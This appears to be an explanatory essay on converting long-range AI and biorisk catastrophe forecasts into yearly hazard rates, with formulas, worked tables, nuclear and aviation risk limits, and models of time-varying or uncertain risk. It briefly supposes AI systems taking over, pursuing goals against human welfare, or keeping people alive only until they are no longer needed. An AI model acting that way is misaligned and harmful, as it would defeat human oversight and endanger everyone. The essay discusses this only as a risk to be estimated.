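Safety regulators mostly express risks per year, while forecasts of AI catastrophe usually cover ten years or more. Converting a forecast to a yearly rate is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that the annual hazard stays the same until the deadline, which few forecasters believe about AI. The result is best read as the constant yearly risk that would produce the forecast probability by the deadline, not as a prediction for any particular year.

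### The formula

The same arithmetic, run in reverse, converts a yearly flood risk into the risk over a whole mortgage. A "1-in-100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* puts the chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage at 26%. That figure comes from multiplying the yearly chances of no flood. A house has a 99% chance of staying dry for one year, 0.99 × 0.99 for two years and 0.99^30, or 74%, for all thirty, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood. Adding 1% thirty times would overstate the risk at 30%.

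Call the annual hazard h. The chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)^T. If P is the cumulative probability over those years, the same chance is also 1 − P, so (1 − h)^T = 1 − P. Taking the T-th root of both sides and rearranging gives:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance of catastrophe within 30 years means a 90% chance of none in that period. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting through each year without a catastrophe is the thirtieth root of 0.9, or about 0.9965, so the yearly risk is about 0.35%. For a 20% forecast, the thirtieth root of 0.8 is about 0.9926, which gives a yearly risk of about 0.74%. A forecast of "10 to 20% within 30 years" is therefore equivalent to a yearly risk between about 1 in 285 and 1 in 135.

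### Yearly probability and continuous rate

Many papers use a slightly different figure, the continuous rate. Suppose we cut a year into n equal slices and give each slice a risk of r/n. The chance of surviving the year is (1 − r/n)^n, which approaches e^(−r) as the slices get thinner. Over T years it is e^(−rT), and setting that equal to 1 − P gives:

r = −ln(1 − P)/T

*A mathematical model and inference method for bacterial colonization in hospital units* defines this rate as the probability per unit of time as the time interval shrinks towards zero. The rate has no upper limit, unlike a yearly probability, which can't exceed 100%. An event with a 99% chance of happening within a year has a rate of 4.6 per year.

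The continuous yearly rate and the probability of the event within a year are almost the same for small risks but differ for large ones. *Cost-effectiveness assessment of liquid biopsy for early detection of lung cancer* starts from a five-year survival of 3.9% for patients with advanced disease and assumes a constant death rate. That rate is 0.65 per year, which gives a 48% chance of dying within a year. Dividing the five-year mortality by five would give only 19%.

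Rates are convenient because they can be added. A rate over six months is half the yearly rate, and if two independent causes could each bring about the event, the total rate is the sum of theirs. Health economists therefore often convert a probability into a rate before calculating the probability for a different period. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, for example, converts a two-year probability of complications into a rate and then into a one-year probability. For readers of AI forecasts, the yearly probability is usually more useful than the rate, because people want to know how likely the event is in the next twelve months.

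### The public forecasts, converted

The table converts the dated statements by Hinton (2024), Hubinger, Turner and Jurkovic. All figures are percentages per year.

| Forecast | Yearly probability | Continuous rate | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, low end: 10% in 30 years | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.333 |
| Hinton, high end: 20% in 30 years | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.667 |
| Hubinger: more than 10% in 10 years | more than 1.05 | more than 1.05 | more than 1.00 |
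| Turner: one in three in 10 years | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.33 |
| Jurkovic: about 50% in about 4 years, without a slowdown | 15.9 | 17.3 | 12.5 |

The decimals let readers check the arithmetic. Anyone quoting a yearly rate for Hinton should be no more precise than "roughly 0.4 to 0.7% a year."

The length of the period needs as much care as the formula. Jurkovic wrote in late November 2026, so he had about 4.1 years in mind, to the end of 2030, which lowers his yearly figure slightly, to 15.6%. Someone who took "by 2030" to mean before 2030 begins would use 3.1 years and get 20%, a bigger error than the one from dividing the probability by the number of years.

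### When division is good enough

Dividing a probability P by its period of T years gives too low an annual hazard whenever T is greater than one. Division gives each year an equal share of the probability, but a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if the world has survived the earlier ones, so equal shares imply a hazard that rises each year. With 50% over four years, each year gets 12.5 percentage points. The world has an 87.5% chance of reaching the second year, so the hazard in that year is 12.5/87.5, or 14.3%. By the fourth year it is 12.5/62.5, or 20%.

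Dividing a 50% risk over four years by four understates the yearly risk. The result, 12.5%, compounds to only 41% over four years. The correct yearly figure is 15.9%, which compounds to 82% over ten years, whereas multiplying 12.5% by ten gives an impossible 125%.

The correct yearly rate is higher than the quotient, P divided by the number of years, and the gap as a percentage of the quotient is roughly half of P. It is about 5% for a forecast of 10%, 11% for 20%, and 27% for 50%. Division is fine for a quick comparison when P is below about 20%, since no forecaster of AI catastrophe can tell 0.67% a year from 0.74%. Above that, the formula is worth using.

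### Converting both ends of a range

A range needs two conversions, one for each end. With the same deadline, a higher probability always gives a higher yearly figure, so the ends stay in order. Each end also keeps its meaning. If 10% and 20% are two people's 30-year forecasts, they imply yearly figures of 0.35% and 0.74% for those same two people. Hubinger's lower bound becomes a lower bound on the yearly figure. Ruth's imprecise credence becomes the whole range of yearly figures from 0.35% to 0.74%, and she has no more reason to choose among them than she had before. Someone who is 80% sure that the right 30-year estimate lies between 10% and 20% should also be 80% sure of the converted range, as long as they accept the constant hazard.

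However, averaging yearly rates gives a different result from averaging the original probabilities and then converting. The difference is negligible here, since the midpoint of the converted range is 0.546% and Owen's 15% converts to 0.540%. It is much larger for a range of 10 to 90% over 30 years. The ends of that range convert to 0.35% and 7.4% a year, with a midpoint of 3.9%, while the original midpoint of 50% converts to 2.3%. If a forecaster's single credence is the average of several 30-year probabilities, the averaging has to come before the conversion.

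### Forecasts that are yearly from the start

Some forecasters give a yearly risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%.

The participants then reconsidered the question under 13 assumptions about what large language models could do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments by early 2026, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures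 against jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

One of these assumptions was already true. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A consistent person who learned only that the condition held would move to their conditional forecast, which here is 1.5%, but that does not necessarily make 1.5% the experts' real forecast.

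Later evidence suggests forecasters did not move that far. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was broader and included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The median fell to 0.2% when they learned the result of a trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2% of those with access to language models completed three laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The sample differed from the first study's, so this isn't a clean test, but it is a good reason not to quote 1.5% as what experts now believe.

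To compare these figures with a 30-year forecast, a writer could use the formula P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, which turns 0.3% a year into 8.6% over 30 years, and 1.5% into 36.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the experts gave an opinion about 2028 and none about 2029 or 2050. To agree with 36.5%, they would have to think that for three decades no vaccine or screening law will lower the average risk and no further progress in AI will raise it. That is unlikely, since they cut their own estimate of the risk by two thirds for two safeguards. It would therefore be false to report that experts see a 36.5% chance of a man-made epidemic by 2056. It would be accurate to write "If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year, the total risk over 30 years would be 36.5%", because this wording makes clear that the extension is the writer's.

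Epidemics can happen more than once, so 0.3% a year for 30 years means an expected 0.09 epidemics but only an 8.6% chance of at least one, because there is a small chance of several. Extinction can happen only once, which makes "the risk in 2030" ambiguous. At Jurkovic's 15.9% a year, the risk in the fourth year is 15.9% if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then. Seen from the start, the chance that it happens in the fourth year is only 9.5%, because there is a 40% chance that it will already have happened.

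### What yearly rates are for

Readers can weigh a yearly risk against yearly costs and benefits. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. It puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a loss of about $100 billion.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, needed yearly rates to work out whether a year of scientific progress does more good than harm. Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median biosecurity expert gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030. Over seven years, that comes to 0.18% a year. Clancy converted each period between deadlines separately and found that the experts' implied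 rate nearly doubled after 2030, which a single conversion of their forecast for 2100 would not have shown.

In nuclear power and other dangerous industries, assessors use yearly rates mainly to compare risks with a limit. As Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, assessors usually divide risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

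Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses boundaries drawn up by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and adds its own for large accidents. They appear in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's objective for reactor core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (NRC, 1997). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits catastrophic aircraft failures to one per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

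| Limit | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, unacceptable above | death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, unacceptable above | death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable below | death of a particular person | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| ONR, unacceptable above | accident at one site that eventually kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| ONR, no further scrutiny below | the same | 1 in 10,000,000 |
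| NRC objective | core damage in one reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| FAA limit | catastrophic failure of one aircraft in constant flight | about 1 in 114,000 |

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the yearly risk of the event. Hinton's 10 to 20% within 30 years converts to a yearly risk 35 to 74 times the level that HSE considers unacceptable for a member of the public, and Turner's one in three within ten years to about 400 times that level. The tournament's superforecasters gave a much lower median of 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100. That comes to about 0.005% a year, which is half the unacceptable level but about 50 times the broadly acceptable one. Under British nuclear standards, an operator would have to reduce even this lower risk as far as reasonably practicable.

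For epidemics, it matters whether one picks a limit on individual risk or on societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines individual risk as the annual probability that a single person dies, and societal risk as the probability of an event with many deaths. If the epidemic in the biorisk study killed exactly 100,000 people, spread evenly over the world, a 0.3% yearly chance of it would give each person a risk of about 1 in 27 million, well inside the broadly acceptable region. But 0.3% is 300 times ONR's unacceptable level for an accident that kills 100. A government that looked only at individual risk could therefore conclude that the risk was acceptable.

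### Why the comparison is rough

The nuclear limits for large accidents apply to one site or one reactor, while a forecast of AI catastrophe covers every AI system in the world. A fairer comparison would add up the risk across sites. A hundred sites, each exactly at ONR's limit for accidents with 100 deaths, would have a combined yearly risk of about 0.1%. Hinton's lower figure is still three and a half times that, and it is for a far worse event. Regulators didn't set any of these limits with human extinction in mind, and a limit for extinction would presumably be much stricter.

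The evidence also differs, although nuclear estimates rely partly on expert judgement too. ONR wants best estimates of accident frequencies, and for a complex plant it expects a model that covers possible faults and the reliability of the safety equipment. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of light-water reactors until 1975. Four years later, the NRC's advisory committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the only or main basis for a decision, but still wanted numerical goals as yardsticks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the nuclear industry still uses experts' estimates. But a nuclear engineer can judge one input at a time and often compare it with operating records, whereas Hinton judged the final outcome directly.

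The same committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that a large fuel melt was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, because sabotage, earthquakes or several failures at once could cause one. If such a low rate is hard to establish for reactors, the superforecasters' 0.005% a year for AI deserves at least as much doubt as Hinton's higher figures.

ONR also tells inspectors not to accept a period of heightened risk just because the average over a longer period is low. The conversion produces this kind of average. Mara's 15% over 30 years comes to 0.54% a year, but Mara puts 6 of those 15 percentage points in the first five years, which is about 1.2% a year.

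ONR's risk framework has no legal status, so it would be wrong to write that AI exceeds "the legal limit for nuclear power". The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a plant whose risk is above the unacceptable level may keep running for a time if nothing practicable would make it safer in the short term. In the United States, the NRC intended its safety goals for general use, not for decisions about particular licences.

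AI has no official yearly risk limit to compare a forecast with. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found no developer that had explicitly set a tolerable level of risk, and noted that in aviation the regulator sets it, not the companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, adding safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. These thresholds don't specify a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so a yearly probability can't be checked against them.

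In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk from AI a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to build AI at all if any risk remained. The result reverses only if extra wealth can keep making people better off without limit, because the gains from success can then outweigh the loss of everyone's future.

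## When the yearly risk changes over time

A constant yearly rate calculated from a forecast matches it at the deadline but can be badly wrong at earlier and later dates. The danger may vary over time, and it may depend on a technology that nobody has built yet. Even if the rate is constant, the forecaster may not know it, and that uncertainty changes the result over long horizons.

### Forecasts with several deadlines

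The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project in which AI systems make the forecasts, covers enough deadlines to show how the yearly risk changes. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), on 10 September 2026 AIRO put the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

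To find the yearly risk between two deadlines, start from the chance of no catastrophe by each. That chance is 99.53% for the end of 2030 and 94% for the end of 2050. Dividing 94 by 99.53 gives 94.4%, the chance that a world still safe at the first date is also safe at the second. The twentieth root of 94.4% is about 99.71%, so the yearly risk in those twenty years is 0.29%. In general, for a probability P₁ within T₁ years and P₂ within T₂ years:

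h = 1 − ((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))^(1/(T₂ − T₁))

| Period | Length in years | Chance of getting through it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 3.3 | 99.54% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 20 | 94.4% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 50 | 93.3% | 0.14% |

Converting only the 2100 figure would give a constant 0.18% a year. That is about 18 times AIRO's figure for the first year and almost 40% too low for 2031 to 2050. Extending the 12-month figure to 2100 would be worse, because 0.01% a year adds up to only 0.7%.

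Separate rates also show what a temporary policy could achieve. Suppose that a treaty removed all the risk for the twenty years from 2031 to 2050 and changed nothing else. Multiplying the chances of getting through the other three periods gives 92.9%, so the risk by 2100 would fall from 12.3% to 7.1%, which is still more than half the original total. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that a common mistake in valuing such efforts is to focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period.

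Past risks differ by period too. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, lists eight nuclear near misses between 1945 and 2020, seven of them between 1950 and 1991. Alfano estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war by dividing the number of incidents by the years covered, correcting for incidents that stayed secret, and multiplying by an assumed chance that an incident escalates. If half the incidents are known and 1.1% escalate, the Cold War rate is 7/(0.5 × 41) × 1.1%, or about 0.38% a year. For the later period, Alfano assumes an average of 29% of that rate, or 0.11% a year. A single average from 1950 to 2020 would be about 0.26%, more than twice the later rate. Alfano acknowledges that these results depend mostly on the assumptions, but they show why an average over a long period can be a poor guide to next year's risk.

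### How far to trust AIRO's curve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts every week from the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Harford's figure of less than 5% by 2050 probably came from a different week, so anyone quoting AIRO should give the date of the run.

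The published figures are medians of four models' forecasts, so each is the midpoint of the middle two. For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the other two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three forecasts were therefore fairly close, and one was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic built all four models, so even close agreement could reflect shared errors.

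A rate calculated from medians may not match the rate implied by any single model's forecasts. If three models give 1%, 2% and 5% for an early date and, in the same order, 2%, 10% and 6% for a later one, the median rises by four points, from 2% to 6%. But two of the models' forecasts rise by one point and the third's rises by eight. To see how an AI model's forecast of the danger changes over time, readers should convert that model's own forecasts before comparing the rates.

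The jump after the first year also looks suspicious. AIRO's figures for a catastrophe from any cause are 0.04% within 12 months, 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Converted in the same way, they give 0.04% for the first year and 0.32% a year from then until the end of 2030. Subtracting AI's share leaves about 0.03% and then 0.18%. Medians don't subtract exactly, but there is no obvious reason for the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics and everything else to rise sixfold after September 2027. The models may give lower yearly risks when asked about short periods, in which case part of AI's jump from 0.01% to 0.14% comes from the form of the question.

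A forecaster's record of accuracy helps only a little in judging long-range forecasts. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. That result is good evidence of the model's skill on questions that are resolved soon, but only indirect evidence of how well it can forecast 2050.

Still, some of the rise probably reflects an expectation that AI will become more capable. AIRO asks each model to forecast the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and then to assume a score at the 75th percentile of that forecast. On that assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

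### Risk that waits for a technology

Many people who worry about AI see little danger in existing systems and a great deal in superintelligence. A hypothetical forecaster, Lena, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance within thirty. She thinks that if it arrives, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe immediately and no chance of causing one later. Her ten-year risk from superintelligence is therefore 0.5 × 20%, or 10%, and her thirty-year risk is 0.8 × 20%, or 16%.

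A reader who knew only Lena's ten-year figure and assumed a constant yearly risk would calculate a thirty-year risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The same method gives 65% over a century, but Lena's own figure can never exceed 20%. Her yearly risk averages 1.05% in the first decade and 0.34% in the next two decades, although she considers superintelligence equally dangerous whenever it comes. The rate falls because four in nine of the possible futures that reach the tenth year without a catastrophe already have superintelligence and are safe.

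*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up as long as humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and does not grow afterwards. The constant-hazard formula suits state risks. For a step risk, the reader needs the chance of the transition by each deadline and the chance that it goes wrong if it happens.

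The chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe can also depend on when it arrives. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Lena could hold a simpler version of this view, with a 30% risk if superintelligence arrives in the first decade and 10% if it arrives in the next two. Her ten-year risk would then be 15% and her thirty-year risk 18%, so most of the thirty-year risk would fall in the first decade.

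Two people with almost the same p(doom) can disagree about how much a later deadline would add. Growiec and Prettner split the probability into four chances: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that, if they don't, it goes wrong later and can't be corrected. Setting all four to 50% gives a total risk of 19%. Making arrival certain and setting the other three to 30%, 30% and 50% gives about 20%. If a later deadline made arrival certain in the first case too, the risk would double to 37.5%, while in the second case it would stay at about 20%. Growiec and Prettner made up these inputs as illustrations, and know of no expert estimates of the four separate chances.

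Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are easier to find. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of scientific progress, and could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Multiplying the 50% chance of arrival by 2038 by the 20% from *The Precipice* would give a risk of about 10% by that date. But Ord gave the two numbers six years apart and for differently defined systems, so readers who combine them should present the 10% as their own estimate.

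News about when superintelligence will arrive can raise a short-range risk forecast without changing a long-range one. If Lena raises her probability that superintelligence arrives within ten years to 70%, but keeps her probability that it arrives within thirty years at 80%, her ten-year risk rises from 10% to 14% while her thirty-year risk stays at 16%.

### Delay, and danger that ends

In Lena's account, catastrophe follows immediately on arrival, but other accounts include a delay. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that keeps people alive until it discovers a technology that lets it do without something humans need. They also describe side effects of rapid growth that make extinction more likely each year. Economists such as Charles Jones, by contrast, treat transformative AI as a one-off gamble.

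A delay between the arrival of superintelligence and a catastrophe affects short-horizon risk most. Suppose Lena expects any catastrophe to come exactly five years after superintelligence arrives. Her ten-year risk then depends on the chance that it arrives within five years, and her thirty-year risk on the chance that it arrives within twenty-five. If she puts these chances at 30% and 75%, her ten-year risk falls from 10% to 6%, but her thirty-year risk falls only from 16% to 15%.

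She might instead spread the danger over the ten years after arrival. A total risk of 20% over those ten years means a yearly risk of 2.2%. The total stays at 20% if the danger then ends, but reaches 89% if the same yearly risk lasts a century. So a forecaster who gives a rate for the dangerous period should also say when they expect it to end.

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils" that only some survive. *High risk, low reward* models this as a high risk per century that drops to a low one after a fixed number of centuries. With a risk of 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity has a 63% chance of lasting another thousand years. If the risk stays at 20%, the chance is 11%. The paper argues that the evidence for such a drop is weak.

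*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers an economic explanation for the drop. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. In the paper's model, yearly risk can rise while dangerous technologies spread, then fall as society spends more on protection. AIRO's curve has that shape, with its peak between 2031 and 2050.

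They also show that humanity can avoid catastrophe forever only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough. AIRO's rate for the late century, 0.14% a year, would make a catastrophe eventually certain if it never fell. If it instead halved every century from 2051, the chance of never having one after that date would be about 76%. Their explanation for the fall assumes that a planner sets safety policy sensibly. Companies racing to release AI systems are not much like that planner, so anyone who expects the danger to pass should say which law, discovery or change in behaviour will end it.

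For some decisions, the date when the danger starts matters little. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumed, for mathematical convenience, that the danger switches on after 15 years, then tested a start next year instead. At the low rates implied by superforecasters' estimates, the change made essentially no difference to the value of science. However, the danger at which science breaks even was about 17% greater with the later start.

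### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose another invented forecaster, Tomas, believes the risk per decade is constant but doesn't know how high it is. He gives equal weight to 2% and 30%. His estimate for the first decade is the average of the two, 16%.

To calculate his risk over thirty years, he has to work out each possibility separately and then average the results. The chance of getting through three decades safely is 0.98³, or 94.1%, if the risk is low, and 0.7³, or 34.3%, if it is high. The average is 64.2%, so his thirty-year risk is about 36%. Treating the risk as a known 16% per decade would give 1 − 0.84³, or 41%. Over a century, the first method gives 58% and the second gives 83%.

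Jensen's inequality explains the difference. For a function that curves upwards, the average of the results is at least as high as the result for the average. The chance of surviving one decade, s, enters the one-decade forecast as it is, so only its average matters. That is why Owen could price a single bet using the average of his estimates, however widely they were spread. The thirty-year forecast uses s³, which curves upwards, so a wider spread raises the chance of survival even if the average stays the same. For two decades the effect has an exact size:

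average of s² = (average of s)² + variance of s

Tomas's two values of s, 0.98 and 0.70, are each 0.14 away from their average of 0.84, so the variance is 0.14², or 0.0196. His uncertainty about s raises his chance of surviving twenty years by this amount, just under two percentage points.

The effect is small for narrow ranges. If Owen spreads his belief evenly over 10 to 20% per thirty years and assumes that the rate continues for ninety years, his total risk is 38.4%. Using 15% throughout gives 38.6%. That difference is too small to need correcting, but a range whose top is at least ten times its bottom, like Tomas's, needs the full calculation.

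A skewed range creates a separate problem, even over a short period. In Alfano's middle scenario, the chance that a nuclear incident escalates has a median of 1.1% but an average of about 3.4%, because the distribution has a long upper tail. The risk from the next incident is the average, so an analyst who uses the median will understate it by a factor of about three.

Ruth refuses to weight the figures in her range, so she can't average them. If her range were 2 to 30% per decade, her thirty-year range would be 6 to 66%. The reader should report both ends rather than 36%, which depends on Tomas's equal weights.

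### A falling rate that comes from ignorance

If the first decade passes without a catastrophe, Tomas should give the lower rate more weight, because a safe decade was more likely under that rate. The weights change in proportion to 0.98 and 0.70, so the low rate now has a weight of 58% and the high rate 42%. His risk for the second decade is 0.583 × 2% + 0.417 × 30%, or 13.7%. After another safe decade, it is 11.5%. His estimate falls even though nothing in the world has become safer. As Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect* of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

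The paper is named after a rule of thumb that things which have lasted longer will go on lasting longer. Ord shows that the rule can hold for an object with a constant hazard, as long as the observer is unsure of the rate. If every continuous yearly rate between zero and K is equally likely, the chance of surviving t years is:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

With K at 10%, the average rate is 5%. The formula gives a 32% chance of surviving thirty years, compared with 22% for a known rate of 5%. After thirty years of survival, the estimated yearly rate falls to about 2.8%.

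Different beliefs about the rate produce different survival curves. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* discusses an animal that stores food without knowing how likely other animals are to steal it. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance that the food survives t years is 1/(1 + kt). At an average of 1% a year, the food has a 50% chance of surviving a century, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 1%.

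The estimated rate stops falling when it reaches the lowest rate the observer considers possible. Tomas's estimate can never go below 2% per decade, however many safe decades pass. Ord also finds that the effect persists if the true hazard grows as a power of time, such as its square, but disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. So a forecaster who believes the danger doubles every few generations of AI models should take little comfort from a run of safe years.

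You can't tell from a published curve whether its rate falls because the forecaster expects the world to become safer or because the forecaster is unsure of the rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a version of this for tasks that AI agents attempt. Agents seem less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on, but the same success curve would appear if each task had its own constant failure rate. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. We can't rerun the world, so the best substitute is to ask the forecaster. The drop in AIRO's rate from 0.29% to 0.14% after 2050 could have either explanation, and the models' written rationales may show which.

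### What a forecast should do as safe years pass

Readers can update AIRO's fixed-date forecasts the same way as Mara's and Jon's. If 2030 ends without an AI catastrophe and nothing else has changed, AIRO's 6% for 2050 should become (6 − 0.47)/99.53, or 5.6%.

The table compares forecasts made at the start with those made after ten safe years. For Lena's rolling forecast, it assumes she originally gave superintelligence an 85% chance of arriving within forty years.

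| View | 30-year risk at the start | Same deadline, 20 years left | New 30-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known risk of 16% per decade | 41% | 29% | 41% |
| Tomas: 2% or 30% per decade | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| Lena, if superintelligence has not arrived | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Lena, if it arrived and caused no catastrophe | 16% | 0% | 0% |

If Lena knew only that no catastrophe had happened, the calculation used for AIRO would lower her fixed-date risk from 16% to 6.7%. But she would surely also know whether superintelligence existed, and her risk should then be either 12% or zero, depending on which was true. Anyone updating an arrival forecast should therefore use the state of the technology as well as the absence of a catastrophe.

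A forecast can rise even after years without a catastrophe. In the version where the danger lasts for ten years after superintelligence arrives, Lena's thirty-year risk starts at about 15%. If superintelligence arrives in the ninth year and causes no catastrophe by the end of the tenth, nine dangerous years remain, and her risk for the original deadline rises to 18%.

A year without a catastrophe should barely change most forecasts. It lowers Tomas's risk for the next decade from 16% to 15.8%, and it should lower AIRO's figure for 2050 by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Larger changes from one year's dashboard to the next must have another cause, such as news, a new set of models or variation between runs.

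### When survival is weak evidence

Survival is evidence for one yearly risk over another only to the extent that the two imply different chances of surviving. A safe decade is 1.4 times as likely at Tomas's low rate as at his high one (0.98 divided by 0.70), which justifies a modest shift toward the low rate. Ten safe years provide almost no evidence for choosing between yearly risks of 0.01% and 0.1%, because the chance of a safe decade is at least 99% at either rate.

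The danger must also have been present during the years used as evidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on humanity's long survival and the record of other mammals, that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. Superintelligence did not exist during any of that history. If Lena is unsure whether its arrival would be 5% or 35% likely to cause a catastrophe, she can't learn which is right from a decade in which nobody builds it.

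Applying Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession to AI still requires a judgement about what counts as a trial. After n trials without a failure, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing. Ten safe years counted as ten trials imply a 48% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, but counted as one trial they imply 33%. The rule also gives the first trial a 50% chance of failure, which hardly anyone believes about a year or a decade of AI.

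Near misses provide more evidence than safe years alone, though often not much more. The chance of seven nuclear crises all ending without war is 99% if 0.1% of crises escalate and 93% if 1.1% do, so seven safe outcomes do little to distinguish those rates, even though one is eleven times the other. They are better evidence against an escalation rate of 12%, which would make seven safe outcomes only 41% likely.

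Extinction adds a further difficulty, which Alfano calls an "anthropic shadow". Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so a count of past extinctions would be zero however high the risk had been. Alfano suspects that the list of nuclear near misses has the same bias, because the worst might have left no observers. The problem is smaller for a catastrophe as AIRO defines it, since an event that killed 10% of humanity would leave billions of people to record it.

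## Comparing forecasts with different deadlines

To move a forecast to a new deadline, a reader has to assume something about how the risk changes from year to year. Many comparisons need no such assumption. They should come first, because nobody can escape their result by preferring a different model. A safe order of work is:

1. Write out both forecasts in full.
2. Check whether one event contains the other, and whether its period does too.
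3. If so, compare the numbers as they stand.
4. If not, look for another deadline or a broader event from the same forecaster that would fit.
5. Convert to a common deadline only if that fails, and try at least two assumptions.

Even professionals sometimes compare forecasts without first checking that they cover the same outcome and deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of AIRO put the LEAP panel's figures next to Dario Amodei's 25%, which it described as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's own words were much vaguer and gave no deadline, so we can't tell from the numbers alone how far he and the panel disagree.

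### The LEAP forecasts

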